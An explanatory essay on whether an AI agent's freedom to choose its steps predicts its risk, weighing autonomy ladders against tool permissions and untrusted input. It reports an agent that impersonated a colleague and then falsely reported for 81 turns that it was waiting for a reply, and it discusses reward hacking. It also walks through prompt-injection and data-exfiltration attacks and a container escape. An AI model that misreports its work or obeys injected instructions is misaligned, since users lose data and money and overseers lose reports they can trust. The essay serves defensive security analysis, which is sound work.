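# Does an AI agent's freedom to choose its next step predict its risk?

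## What workflow-to-agent ladders rank

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, chooses its own next step and uses software tools to carry it out. In a workflow, or fixed pipeline, programmers choose the steps in advance and the model only fills them in. Many designs fall between the two, and developers have ranked them in "ladders", with fixed pipelines at the bottom and self-directed agents at the top. The ladders rank designs by control-flow autonomy, which is how far the model, rather than prewritten code, decides what the system does next and when it stops. Developers made the ladders to help each other choose a design, but readers can easily take them as a scale of danger too, because a program that picks its own steps sounds harder to control than one that can't.

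Two hypothetical systems show why that reading needs checking. In the first, a company automates its bill payments. Suppliers email invoices to an accounts address, and every few minutes a script passes each new message to an LLM, which extracts the supplier's name, the bank account and the amount. The script sends those values to the company's bank, which makes the payment without anyone reviewing it first. The model never decides what happens next, because payment always follows extraction.

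Suppose the same company also runs a coding agent. A developer gives it a bug report and a copy of the company's source code, on an isolated machine with no network connection and no passwords or keys. The model opens files, rewrites them, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again for as long as it judges useful. Nobody approves the individual steps, and the developer receives a proposed change at the end. The cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, comes close to this. A setup phase may use the network to install what the project needs. The system then removes any stored secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

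The coding agent ranks far higher on any ladder of control-flow autonomy, but the invoice pipeline looks more dangerous, at least to the company's money. Anyone who knows the address can write what the model reads, and a payment to the wrong account may never be recovered. While it runs, the coding agent can do little worse than spoil its copy of the code and waste computing time. A bad change could still reach customers, but only if a developer accepts it, perhaps without reading it closely. These two systems are invented, so they show only that the riskier system can rank lower, not how often it does in practice.

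### The parts of such a system

Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run, including its branches and loops. The invoice pipeline always collects, extracts, then pays. An LLM on its own only produces text, so to let it act, programmers supply tools, which are functions it can call by name. In a tool call, the model writes the tool's name and the values to give it, and the orchestration code (the software around the model) reads that text and runs the function. Hugging Face's lesson *What is an Agent?* gives the example of an assistant that writes `send_message_to("Manager", "Can we postpone today's meeting?")`, after which the code sends the email. The model has no direct access to the mail server, so developers can write the orchestration code to reject a call.

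Tool permissions determine what a tool call can do. A mail tool, for example, might be allowed to read an inbox but not to send from it. A side effect is a change that an action makes outside the system, such as a bank transfer. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the side effect, and how much effort or money that takes. For example, when a user starts Codex in a folder under version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files, it recommends a mode in which the agent may edit freely. In other folders, it recommends read-only mode. It also stops the agent from writing to the folder that stores the saved history. The likely reason for both is that a bad edit is easy to undo when the old version is still there.

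Untrusted input is anything the system reads that someone other than its operator or user could have written, including every invoice in the accounts inbox. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in such input, for example a line in tiny print telling the model to report a different account number. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* attributes this weakness to LLMs receiving instructions and data through the same channel, with nothing to keep them apart. The attacker is the user in direct injection, while in indirect injection the attacker plants text that ends up in someone else's session. NVIDIA considers the indirect kind more serious. The invoice pipeline is vulnerable to indirect injection, and also to ordinary fraud, since a convincing fake invoice needs no hidden instructions.

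A sandbox, such as the coding agent's machine, is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach. According to *Sandbox*, a page of OpenAI's Codex manual, the limits cover every program the agent starts as well as its own file edits, so the agent cannot bypass them by running another tool.

### Two ladders

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, which the developer of the Claude models published in December 2024, draws a single line. Workflows run models and tools along "predefined code paths". In agents, LLMs "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Below the line Anthropic describes five patterns, in roughly rising order of complexity:

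- Prompt chaining, where each model call works on the output of the one before. A system might write marketing copy and then translate it.
- Routing, where a model sorts an input into a category and code sends it down the matching branch, say refunds or technical support.
- Parallelization, where several calls run at once and code combines the results, sometimes by a vote.
- Orchestrator-workers, where a central model splits a task into subtasks that nobody listed in advance and hands them to other model calls.
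- Evaluator-optimizer, where one call writes, another criticizes, and the two repeat.

The invoice pipeline is simpler than any of these patterns, with one model call per email, but it is still a workflow because code fixes the path. Agents rank above all five patterns, though Anthropic describes them as simple to build, usually as an LLM that uses tools in a loop and chooses each action based on the result of the last. The line between workflows and agents is less sharp than the definitions suggest, because an orchestrator in a workflow already decides what work to do. Even the basic building block of all Anthropic's patterns, a model with search, tools and memory, can write its own search queries and pick its own tools.

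Later the same month, Hugging Face published a ladder with finer steps alongside smolagents, a software library for building agents. Hugging Face engineers Aymeric Roucher, Merve Noyan and Thomas Wolf argued that most real-life problems do not fit a predetermined workflow (reported in InfoQ, 2025). Hugging Face's *What are agents?* treats agency as a continuous spectrum, set by how much power the programmer gives the model over the workflow. It gives each level a star rating and one line of code.

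| Level | What the model's output does | Code pattern | Stars at launch | Stars now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Has "no impact on program flow" | `process_llm_output(llm_response)` | 0 | 0 |
| Router | Picks a branch | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | 1 | 1 |
| Tool call | Picks a function and its inputs | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | 2 | 2 |
| Multi-step agent | Decides whether to go on | `while llm_should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | 3 | 2 |
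| Multi-agent | Starts another agentic workflow | `if llm_trigger(): execute_agent()` | 3 | 3 |
| Code agent | Writes code, including new tools | `def custom_tool(args): ...` | no such row | 3 |

In a router, the programmer writes both branches and the model's answer determines which one runs. A multi-step agent runs in a loop, and the programmer doesn't fix the number of steps or their order. The loop keeps a memory of the task so far, prompts the model for an action, carries it out, adds the result to the memory and checks whether to continue.

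The invoice pipeline gets no stars because the same steps run whatever the model answers. But the pattern in that row doesn't specify what `process_llm_output` does with the answer, which could be anything from displaying a summary to paying a stranger. In the invoice pipeline, the model doesn't choose the next step but fully determines the account number, and the stars measure only its control over the steps.

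Neither Hugging Face nor Anthropic offers its ladder as a measure of risk, though both advise restraint in using agents. Hugging Face recommends plain code, for reliability, wherever it can handle every request. Anthropic warns that agents cost more and can compound their own errors, so it advises developers to test them extensively in sandboxes.

### What has changed since 2024

Hugging Face has changed the ranking in its smolagents table. The launch version, which gives multi-step agents three stars, survives in Hugging Face's own course and in *Agents, agents, better agents…*, a blog post by Staron, a professor of software engineering. The revised version adds code agents to the top level and gives multi-step agents two stars, so the same agent looping through a fixed set of tools now ranks lower. A system now moves from two stars to three when the model can make new tools or start other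 agents, so the ranking reflects what the system can do as much as who orders the steps. NVIDIA, whose own autonomy levels concern only program flow, likewise objects that the smolagents table combines the risks of tool use with the complexity of the flow.

The software developer Simon Willison's blog post *Building effective agents* (20 December 2024) quoted Anthropic's definition of agents and paraphrased its definition of workflows. Anthropic has since put newer models into the examples on its page, but the page still has the quoted words, and its definition of workflows still fits the paraphrase. However, the set of systems that Anthropic calls workflows has changed. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) compares a workflow to an assembly line in which the overall path is fixed but each station may hold an agent that reasons and uses tools freely. Anthropic's longer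 guide for businesses, *Building Effective AI Agents*, defines workflows as "predefined and static" but allows a model to decide the routing inside them. A fixed sequence of free-running agents has no obvious place on a one-dimensional ladder, because its rung depends on whether one ranks the whole sequence or the agents within it.

A feature that Anthropic added to its coding tool, Claude Code, in late May 2026 makes the distinction between workflows and agents even harder to apply. In a dynamic workflow, the model writes a program that starts tens to hundreds of subagents, which are separate model sessions with their own tasks (Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*). Other software then runs that program. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* compares this with the tool's older methods under the heading "Who decides what runs next". Claude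 chooses the next step turn by turn when it uses ordinary subagents, whereas the script determines it in a workflow. The system is literally a workflow, since code fixes the order before anything runs, but the model wrote that code moments earlier for this one task. In the older kind of workflow, which Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) calls static, developers write a script to cover every case.

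A dynamic workflow belongs near the top of the ladder if the ranking is by who chose the steps, but lower if it is by whether a person can read the steps before they run. It ranks lower on the second criterion because in Claude Code's manual mode the user can open the script before approving it, though in other modes the run may start without a prompt. The second criterion seems more useful for safety, but the 2024 definitions do not separate the two.

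In Claude Code, the rung can change while the permissions stay the same, because the subagents' tool calls go through the same permission checks and sandboxing as any other tool call in the session. Before version 2.1.210, untrusted input could also change the rung. The keyword that starts a dynamic workflow worked even when it arrived in a relayed comment on a pull request (a proposed code change), and on many public projects strangers can leave such comments.

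### Three things people call autonomy

Part of the trouble is that "autonomy" can mean that the model picks the next step, that no person approves what the system does, or that the model is able to manage without help. Definitions of "agent" differ in similar ways. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find that the term still has no widely accepted meaning. They compare Anthropic's definition, which depends on who directs the process, with OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". By OpenAI's wording, the invoice pipeline is an agent, because it pays bills on the company's behalf without asking anyone. Lassiter and Bent themselves define autonomy as an ability, the capacity to operate without external guidance. Some schemes separate some of these meanings. AWS, for example, lists human oversight separately from the agency a system has permission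 to use. Other schemes rank agents by the role that remains for the user.

A single product can have high autonomy in one sense and low autonomy in another. Codex has one setting for what the sandbox allows and another for when the agent must ask for approval. Under the "untrusted" approval policy, the model has high control-flow autonomy because it chooses every command, but human oversight is close because anything except known-safe read operations needs a person's approval. Under the "never" policy, nobody approves anything. The agent can only read files if the sandbox is read-only, while nothing confines it if it has full access, a combination OpenAI marks as not recommended. All three configurations sit on the same rung of the ladder, since the model and the loop are the same.

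Model ability also varies independently of a system's place on the ladder. One of Anthropic's examples of routing, a low rung, sends easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a more capable model. Replacing either model with a much stronger one would not change the control flow.

### What a ladder would have to do

Safety-relevant control is the ability of developers and users to foresee, limit, stop or undo what a system does. It need not depend on who controls the next step. For example, when OpenAI uses Codex internally, the model chooses the steps, but OpenAI lets only low-risk everyday actions run without interruption, stops higher-risk ones for review, and keeps logs so that staff can see afterwards what the agent did.

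The company with the two systems can predict less about its coding agent than about its invoice pipeline, but it can more easily limit, stop and undo what the agent does. It knows every step the pipeline will take, though not who will get the money, since that depends on the email. It can limit the loss by capping payments, but it can stop a bad payment only if someone happens to be watching, and it may be unable to undo one. It has almost no idea which commands the coding agent will run, but the sandbox limits all of them, the developer can halt the run at any point, and deleting the copy undoes everything.

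A ladder tracks this kind of control only if a higher rung means less of it, other things equal. Testing that requires moving the choice of steps from code to model within one system, while keeping the same model, tools, permissions, inputs and approval rules. Foresight should drop almost by definition. The effect on the other three powers is less clear. A sandbox restricts a command the same way whether code or the model chose it, and a bank transfer is equally hard to recall in both cases. Stopping the system could become easier or harder, because a long run gives people more time to step in but also more to watch. Claude Code comes close to a fair comparison because it applies the same permission checks in both cases, but a dynamic workflow also runs many more agents at once, so the control flow isn't the only difference.

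The rung would also have to predict harm about as well as the alternatives do: what the tools may do, whether their effects can be undone, and whether outsiders can write what the system reads. This has to be tested across real systems, which usually differ in more than the model's freedom, and the answer may depend on the type of harm, such as the operator losing money or its customers' private data leaking. A ladder could meet the first condition and fail this one if the model's freedom matters a little and permissions matter a great deal. It could also meet this one and fail the first if developers tend to give their most self-directed systems the widest permissions, because the rung would then predict harm without causing it. An insurer could still use such a ladder to set a price, but a developer who relied on it to make a system safer, by rewriting an agent as a fixed pipeline with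 the same credentials and inbox, could leave most of the danger in place.

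## The case that risk rises as the model controls more steps

Some researchers think that risk rises with each level of the ladder, and the fullest argument for this comes from Hugging Face. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adapts Hugging Face's smolagents ladder and argues that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. The paper opposes only the top level, and argues that systems that leave people some control can offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

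They call all five of their levels "agents", even the simple processor at the bottom. Systems that start other systems no longer have their own row, and the top level is for models that write and run new code.

| Level | What people control | What the system controls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Everything | Nothing |
| Router | How functions work | When they run |
| Tool call | Which functions run | How they run |
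| Multi-step agent | Which functions exist | Which to run, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | Nothing | Everything |

Mitchell and colleagues then examine how 14 values, drawn from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, fare as the level rises. For flexibility, privacy, safety and security, higher levels bring only more risk. For accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust and truthfulness, higher levels magnify flaws that the model has at every level. For example, a person can catch a simple processor's factual error by ordinary fact-checking, while a multi-step agent may build further conclusions on such an error. For the other five values, such as efficiency and assistiveness, both benefit and risk increase.

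These ratings are reasoned judgments, not measurements of harm, and some are questionable. For example, the rating for humanlikeness rises with the level, even though the explanation given for it is that every level carries the same risk. The case therefore depends on the mechanisms behind the ratings.

An earlier paper supplies some of them. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that make a system more "agentic", especially in combination:

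- Underspecification: people give the system a goal but not the way to reach it.
- Directness of impact: the system's actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness: the system acts as if it had a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over a long period.

Only underspecification is close to control-flow autonomy. Chan and colleagues also separate agency from autonomy, by which they mostly mean working without a human operator. Many factory robots are highly autonomous in that sense but, in their view, have no agency, because the robots affect little beyond the product they make.

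### Errors compound over many steps

Suppose a task needs *n* steps, the system gets each one right with probability *p*, and an error at one step doesn't change the odds at the next. The chance of getting every step right is then *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, that is about 0.37, so the system makes at least one mistake in about 63% of runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the chance of a perfect run falls below one half at 69 steps. If the system erred once in a thousand steps instead of once in a hundred, that would happen at 693 steps. Small gains in single-step accuracy can therefore greatly extend the tasks a model can finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* against claims that progress is slowing.

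The independence assumption fails in both directions for real agents. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and knowledge they needed, so that only execution could go wrong. The models made more errors when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but letting a model reason before answering reduced it.

Agents also notice mistakes and fix them. Duan, Jia and colleagues studied 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs (*When to Intervene?*, 2026). The agents recovered without outside help from 725 of 1,403 errors, typically within two or three steps. The recovery rate was 54.8% on a benchmark of general computer use and 32.8% on one of web tasks. On tasks where all three models under comparison made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of them and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. Both models are now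 old, so current rates may well be higher. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none, though easier tasks may explain part of that gap.

Wang and colleagues use a three-state model to illustrate how much recovery matters. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, while a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently and some chance of recovering. About 10% of runs get through 100 steps without failing permanently if the chance of recovery is zero, compared with about 60% if it is 25%.

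Agents usually need some outside sign that something is wrong before they can recover from a mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models relying only on their own reasoning don't reliably improve their answers and can make them worse. Even with a sign, agents don't always recover. Wang and colleagues used an LLM to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record held signs of the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases the agents didn't act on them. The sample includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents do act on such signs.

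This arithmetic doesn't depend on who picks the next step. Errors multiply in the same way in a fixed chain of 100 model calls, and the chain can't go back to repair one unless a programmer has written a check. Nor does a long run have to fail. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a method that splits a task into the smallest possible steps and corrects errors along the way. A model that chooses its own steps can run for longer than anyone planned, which allows more errors, but it can also notice a mistake and try something else. Which effect is larger probably depends on the model and the task.

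The formula also gives the chance of a flawed run, not the chance of harm. An agent that goes wrong at step 70 of a research report may waste only a few hours of its user's time, whereas the invoice pipeline can lose a company's money with a single model call.

### Nobody can list the paths beforehand

A fixed pipeline has one path and a router with five branches has five, so developers can test every path. An agent that picks one of ten tools at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences, before counting the different inputs it could pass to each tool.

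Wang and colleagues describe a run that no test plan is likely to have included. In a simulated software company, an agent had to use the company chat to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent had administrator rights and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

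Mitchell and colleagues worry in particular about combinations of operations, because operations that each look safe can do harm in sequence. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a hypothetical agent with a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's text causes the agent to treat valid records as old, so it deletes them and then emails the summary and the data to an outsider. The agent had permission for both actions, so a check that examines one call at a time could pass the whole attack.

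This mechanism depends more clearly than the others on who picks the next step, because programmers who fix the order of steps also fix which combinations can occur. But the tools still determine how much harm an unexpected combination can do. Without administrator rights, the agent in the chat program couldn't have renamed the account. Developers can also test every path and still miss a dangerous input. The invoice pipeline's developers could run its single path a thousand times without encountering the one email that redirects a payment.

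### People check less of what happens

Developers build agents partly so that people don't have to approve each action, and Mitchell and colleagues count this lack of oversight among the safety and security risks of agents. They close with a false alarm from 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The episode is a good argument for human checks, but it gives little support to the claim that risk rises as the model controls more steps, because what happened didn't depend on whether the computers chose their own steps.

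Approval can also change while the control flow stays the same, as it does in Codex. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a page from a security organization that publishes rankings of software risks, divides the problem into excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. By the last it means that the system carries out high-impact actions without independent approval, whoever or whatever chose them. Its example is an assistant that summarizes a user's email, until a malicious message tricks it into forwarding sensitive information to an attacker. OWASP offers three ways to prevent this:

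- Use a mail tool that has no function for sending.
- Give the assistant read-only access to the mail service.
- Make the user review each draft and press "send".

Any of the three would block the forwarding, and the model could go on choosing its own steps under all of them.

Approval is still linked to how many steps the model controls. A reviewer can read a pipeline's fixed steps once, which in effect checks every later run. Nobody can do that for an agent, because the steps don't exist until the model picks them. Any review has to happen during the run, when there may be hundreds of steps and little time. So when approval is left out, reviewers lose more foresight with an agent than with a pipeline.

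### A wrong aim can work through many actions

A system can also do harm by competently pursuing the wrong goal. Chan and colleagues discuss reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, an AI trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to score well by leaving the course and circling forever instead of finishing the race. They also discuss instrumental goals, such as gaining money or influence over other people, which are useful for almost any purpose. They cite early evidence that further training with rewards made language models express such goals more often, but caution that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it. A person who inspects one decision may also miss the problem, because a single decision is unlikely to reveal the plan it belongs to.

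The model's freedom matters here because a system can search for unexpected routes to a goal only if something other than prewritten code picks the steps. The model's ability also matters, and the rung doesn't reflect it. Chan and colleagues report that larger models or longer training can abruptly increase reward hacking. A wrong aim can also cause harm in a system that isn't an agent. Chan and colleagues' examples of slow, widespread harm include a rent-setting algorithm that may have helped raise housing costs across the United States, and they note that even systems making low-stakes decisions can do such damage in aggregate. A fixed system does it by repeating the same act many times, though it can't look for a way around an obstacle as an agent can.

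### Writing code is both a rung and a permission

Mitchell and colleagues single out agents that write and run their own code because these agents can cause security breaches that their developers didn't foresee. At the first four levels, they argue, developers control the code the system can reach, so they can limit a breach, for instance by blocking communication with third parties.

Letting a model run code gives it control over more steps, because the program it writes has its own loops and branches. It also gives the model broader permissions, because the program can do whatever its machine and credentials allow. Control over steps and permissions can vary separately. A fixed pipeline could ask a model for a database command and always run the answer, which would give the model almost no control over the order of steps but a great deal over the data. A multi-step agent with only one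 tool can do nearly anything on a computer if that tool runs any command. OWASP advises developers to avoid such open-ended tools and, for example, to give an application that needs to save a file a tool that only writes files. This narrows the model's permissions without changing its choice of steps.

The definition of full autonomy also requires that the system be able to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", a condition missing from the code pattern. The coding agent on its isolated machine writes and runs code within constraints, so it matches the pattern for the top level but doesn't meet the definition. If only unconstrained systems count as fully autonomous, it is nearly true by definition that they are the hardest to control. Developers can block outside communication for model-written code too, by cutting off the network.

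The remaining worry, that constraints fail, is reasonable. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Auto-GPT, an early agent, in which a web page contained instructions to download and run a script. The agent did so inside a container, a kind of sandbox, but a configuration mistake let the script escape.

### "Least agency" as security advice

In December 2025 OWASP published a list of ten risks for agentic applications. OWASP's list for LLM applications already had an entry on excessive agency, but Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that they felt the need to go deeper. The new list introduced a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as granting agents the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. The name resembles least privilege, the older rule that a program should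 have only the access it needs.

According to Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, OWASP recommends countering tool misuse with least agency, least privilege for tools, approval of individual actions, sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic. OWASP lists least agency separately from least privilege, so it evidently considers autonomy worth limiting in its own right. However, the advice includes no estimate of how much harm least agency would prevent once the other measures were in place.

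Not all ten risks require a model that picks its own steps. To illustrate cascading failures, Sotiropoulos imagines a detection agent that mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack. Other defense agents accept the alert and run automated playbooks that shut down services unnecessarily. Playbooks are typically procedures people wrote in advance, so fixed steps could cause much of that damage.

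Security practitioners seem increasingly worried about excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for LLM applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. But OWASP's 2025 definition of excessive agency includes unnecessary tools and permissions as well as missing approval, so its higher ranking is not specifically evidence that risk rises as the model controls more steps.

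### The ladder as a proxy

Defenders of the ladder can concede most of these points and still argue that a system's rung is a useful warning. A model that chooses its own steps is of little use without several tools to choose from, and people who delegate a long task rarely want to approve every action. If systems on the higher rungs usually have broad tools and lack approval, the rung helps predict risk even when the danger comes from those features rather than from the model's freedom to pick its next step. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes a combination of this kind: agents can retrieve sensitive data, call tools and act under real identities, so risks that security teams used to handle separately now occur together. But this is a vendor's description of its own market, and it doesn't measure how many systems combine these features.

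Mitchell and colleagues want developers to adopt common levels of agent autonomy so that they and their users better understand the risks. Chan and colleagues suggest that society might set a threshold of agency above which a system could not work in sectors such as energy, finance or health care. They also call for measures of agency, so that researchers can study when agency causes harm rather than merely occurring alongside it.

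How well the proxy works depends on how often these properties occur separately in practice, which usage data can help show. It also depends on what else people know. A customer may learn from a product page that something is an "agent" but find nothing about its credentials, and then the rung is better than no information. The developer can look up the permissions, so they have less reason to infer them from the rung.

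A proxy can also stop working once rules depend on it. If a threshold for health care measured mainly control flow, a company could get under it by fixing the order of its system's steps without reducing the system's access to patients' records.

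## The case that risk lies in tools and untrusted input

Many security researchers would look at the access to those records before the order of the steps. They think risk depends on how much damage a system's tools can do and whether an attacker's text can reach those tools. NVIDIA set out a detailed version of this position in 2025. NVIDIA's own ladder ranks systems by control flow alone, but the company warns that higher levels "do not inherently represent increasing risk".

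| Level | What the model decides | Possible paths | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: inference API | Nothing, as one request leads to one model call | A single call | Ordinary API security |
| 1: deterministic system | Nothing about the order of steps | One line | Trace the data by hand and order the steps to keep untrusted data out of sensitive tools |
| 2: weakly autonomous system | Whether and how to call tools or models, at fixed decision points | Branches, no loops | List every data flow, isolate or clean untrusted data, consider human approval |
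| 3: fully autonomous system | Whether, when and how to call tools, how to change the plan, when to stop | Branches and loops | Trace untrusted data during the run, always clean it, consider human approval |

The coding agent on its isolated machine belongs at level 3. The invoice pipeline fits level 1 best. It makes only one model call, like a level 0 system. But NVIDIA assumes a level 0 system takes no further action on the model's output, and the pipeline sends money.

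### Why loops make paths hard to list

If a system makes *n* choices with *b* options each, it can take *b*ⁿ different paths. With three options, two choices give 9 paths, five give 243 and ten give 59,049. At level 2 the programmers fix the decision points, so *n* has a limit and they can, in principle, list every path. At level 3 the model also decides when to stop, so the total includes runs of every length and has no upper bound unless the number of steps is limited. With three options and a limit of ten steps, the total is 3 + 9 + 27 + … + 59,049 = 88,572 paths.

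The number of possible paths grows rapidly when a system has a choice inside a loop. A loop alone doesn't cause this growth. Anthropic's evaluator-optimizer pattern alternates between writing and criticism, with only one option at each step, so it has only one path for any given number of rounds.

For security, though, *b*ⁿ overstates the difficulty of review. A reviewer can check pairs of tools, instead of reading 88,572 paths, to learn whether text from a web page could influence a payment. Three tools make only nine ordered pairs, counting each tool paired with itself. If the model can call any tool at any time, the output of each can influence the next call to any of them. The reviewer of a free-running loop therefore quickly reaches the worst possible answer, which is yes for every pair. In a system without loops, the answer for a given pair may be no.

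### Separating the tools from the flow

NVIDIA therefore separates what an attacker could do with each tool from how hard it is to draw a security boundary, a line that untrusted data must not cross. It counts a tool as potentially sensitive if the tool needs the user's delegated authority or changes something physical. Examples include tools that make purchases, send emails or set thermostats. If a system has no such tool, the main thing an attacker can achieve is misinformation, however complex the workflow.

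A fixed pipeline with a sensitive tool can therefore be fairly safe if untrusted input doesn't reach that tool. A fully autonomous system can also be fairly safe if it has no sensitive tools and something checks its output before anyone uses it. This is why NVIDIA objects to the smolagents table, where a system can gain stars for either autonomy or tool access. Moving from a router to a tool call adds a star, even if the model is only choosing between two harmless lookups. NVIDIA accepts that the stars give a quick impression of a whole system, but a developer can't tell from them whether to remove a tool or simplify the flow.

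NVIDIA based this view on its early experience of securing such systems, and its later tests fit it. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, covers six months of attacks by its red team, a group that tries to break into systems to find their weaknesses. The targets ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that are always on. When an agent proved exploitable, the team typically found the same weaknesses, whatever software framework the developers had used:

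- People with no business using the agent could give it instructions.
- Its tools could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted its outgoing network connections.
- It could read passwords or keys in plain text.

All four weaknesses concern access. Where developers had restricted the network properly, the attackers had to do everything through the agent itself, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. The tests show that access matters a great deal, but they included no fixed pipelines for comparison, so they can't rule out that control flow matters too. NVIDIA also doesn't report how often each weakness occurred.

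NVIDIA's more recent *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* (August 2026) sorts agents into four security profiles by their authority, the harm they could do and the likelihood of adversarial behavior, but not by control flow. A coding agent with disposable data and no production credentials falls into the first profile, which needs the lightest controls, even if the agent chooses its steps freely.

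### Following the taint

To find where untrusted data could do damage, NVIDIA recommends taint tracing. The developer marks data from untrusted sources as tainted, and the mark spreads to everything the data influences. If it reaches a sensitive tool, the system blocks the call or asks a person to authorize it again. For the invoice pipeline, a developer can do this on paper:

1. **Collect.** The script fetches an email. Anyone could have written it, so it is tainted.
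2. **Extract.** The model reads the email and returns a name, an account number and an amount. The email could have influenced any of these, so all three are tainted.
3. **Pay.** The script passes the three values to the bank. Payment is a sensitive tool, so the developer has found a dangerous flow.

The steps never change, so this one check covers every future run. NVIDIA writes that reordering the steps is often enough at level 1. For example, a pipeline that reads product reviews and then places the office's standing order for paper could place the order first. Reordering can't help with the invoices because the payment depends on what the email contains. But the company could take account numbers from its own supplier records, which would keep the attacker's text out of the most dangerous field.

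Now suppose that the company replaces the pipeline with a bookkeeping agent. It runs in a loop, with one tool that reads the supplier records, one that reads the inbox and one that pays. A run might go like this:

1. The model reads the supplier records, which only staff can edit. Its context, meaning everything it has read so far in the run, is clean.
2. It pays a regular bill listed there. The software allows this.
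3. It reads the inbox. The new email is tainted and joins the context, so the whole context is now tainted.
4. It opens the supplier records again. The records are clean, but the email may have influenced which one the model looked up, and the model now reads the two together.
5. It tries to pay another bill. The software stops the payment or asks a person.

The same tool was safe at step 2 and dangerous at step 5. The developer can't map out in advance when the tool will be safe, because in another run the model might read the inbox first. Software therefore has to track taint from untrusted input while the agent works. In their talk *From Prompts to Pwns*, NVIDIA security researchers Lynch and Harang (2025) summarize the principle as "Once tainted, always untrusted".

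NVIDIA calls taint tracing at level 3 "almost intractable" in the general case, which seems too pessimistic for a crude version that keeps a single label for the whole context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses the usual labels, **T** for trusted and **U** for untrusted, ordered **T** ⊑ **U**. A result takes the highest label among its inputs, so one untrusted input makes it untrusted. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an experimental feature in GitHub's command-line coding agent that works this way. It updates the label after each tool result and checks it before certain tool calls, but it doesn't yet cover every tool.

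Keeping a tainted agent useful is harder, because a strict policy soon leaves it unable to do anything important without asking. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that keeps some untrusted results out of the model's context so that the agent stays untainted for longer. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks and attacks for agents, whereas practical attacks succeeded when its policy checks were turned off. With the checks on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, a reasoning model. Both models are now old, but the security guarantee depends on the policy checks rather than the model's judgment.

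It is also hard to determine exactly what a piece of tainted text influenced. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why methods made for ordinary programs fail here. A model may paraphrase the text, so that no copied words remain. The text may change which tool the model calls without appearing in the call, as when a poisoned search result leads an agent to send its research to an outside address. Or the agent may save the text to memory and use it in a later session that looks harmless by itself.

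Their tool, NeuroTaint, looks for all three. On their benchmark of 400 scenarios, it had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. F1 has a maximum of 1 and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. The gap may be smaller elsewhere, because Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around these three kinds of influence. NeuroTaint examines the records after a run has finished, so it can explain an attack but can't stop one in progress.

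### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025) that an attacker can easily steal a user's data if a system combines three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Checking for these three things is simpler than tracing how untrusted data moves through a system, which most people who connect tools to a chatbot will never do.

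One of Willison's examples is GitHub's official connector for AI systems, which provided all three. It could read public issues (bug reports and requests that anyone may file), read private code and publish changes. In an attack Microsoft describes, a stranger files an issue requesting information from a private project. An agent working for someone with access to both projects reads the issue, finds the information and posts it publicly. Willison lists similar attacks on more than a dozen other products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot.

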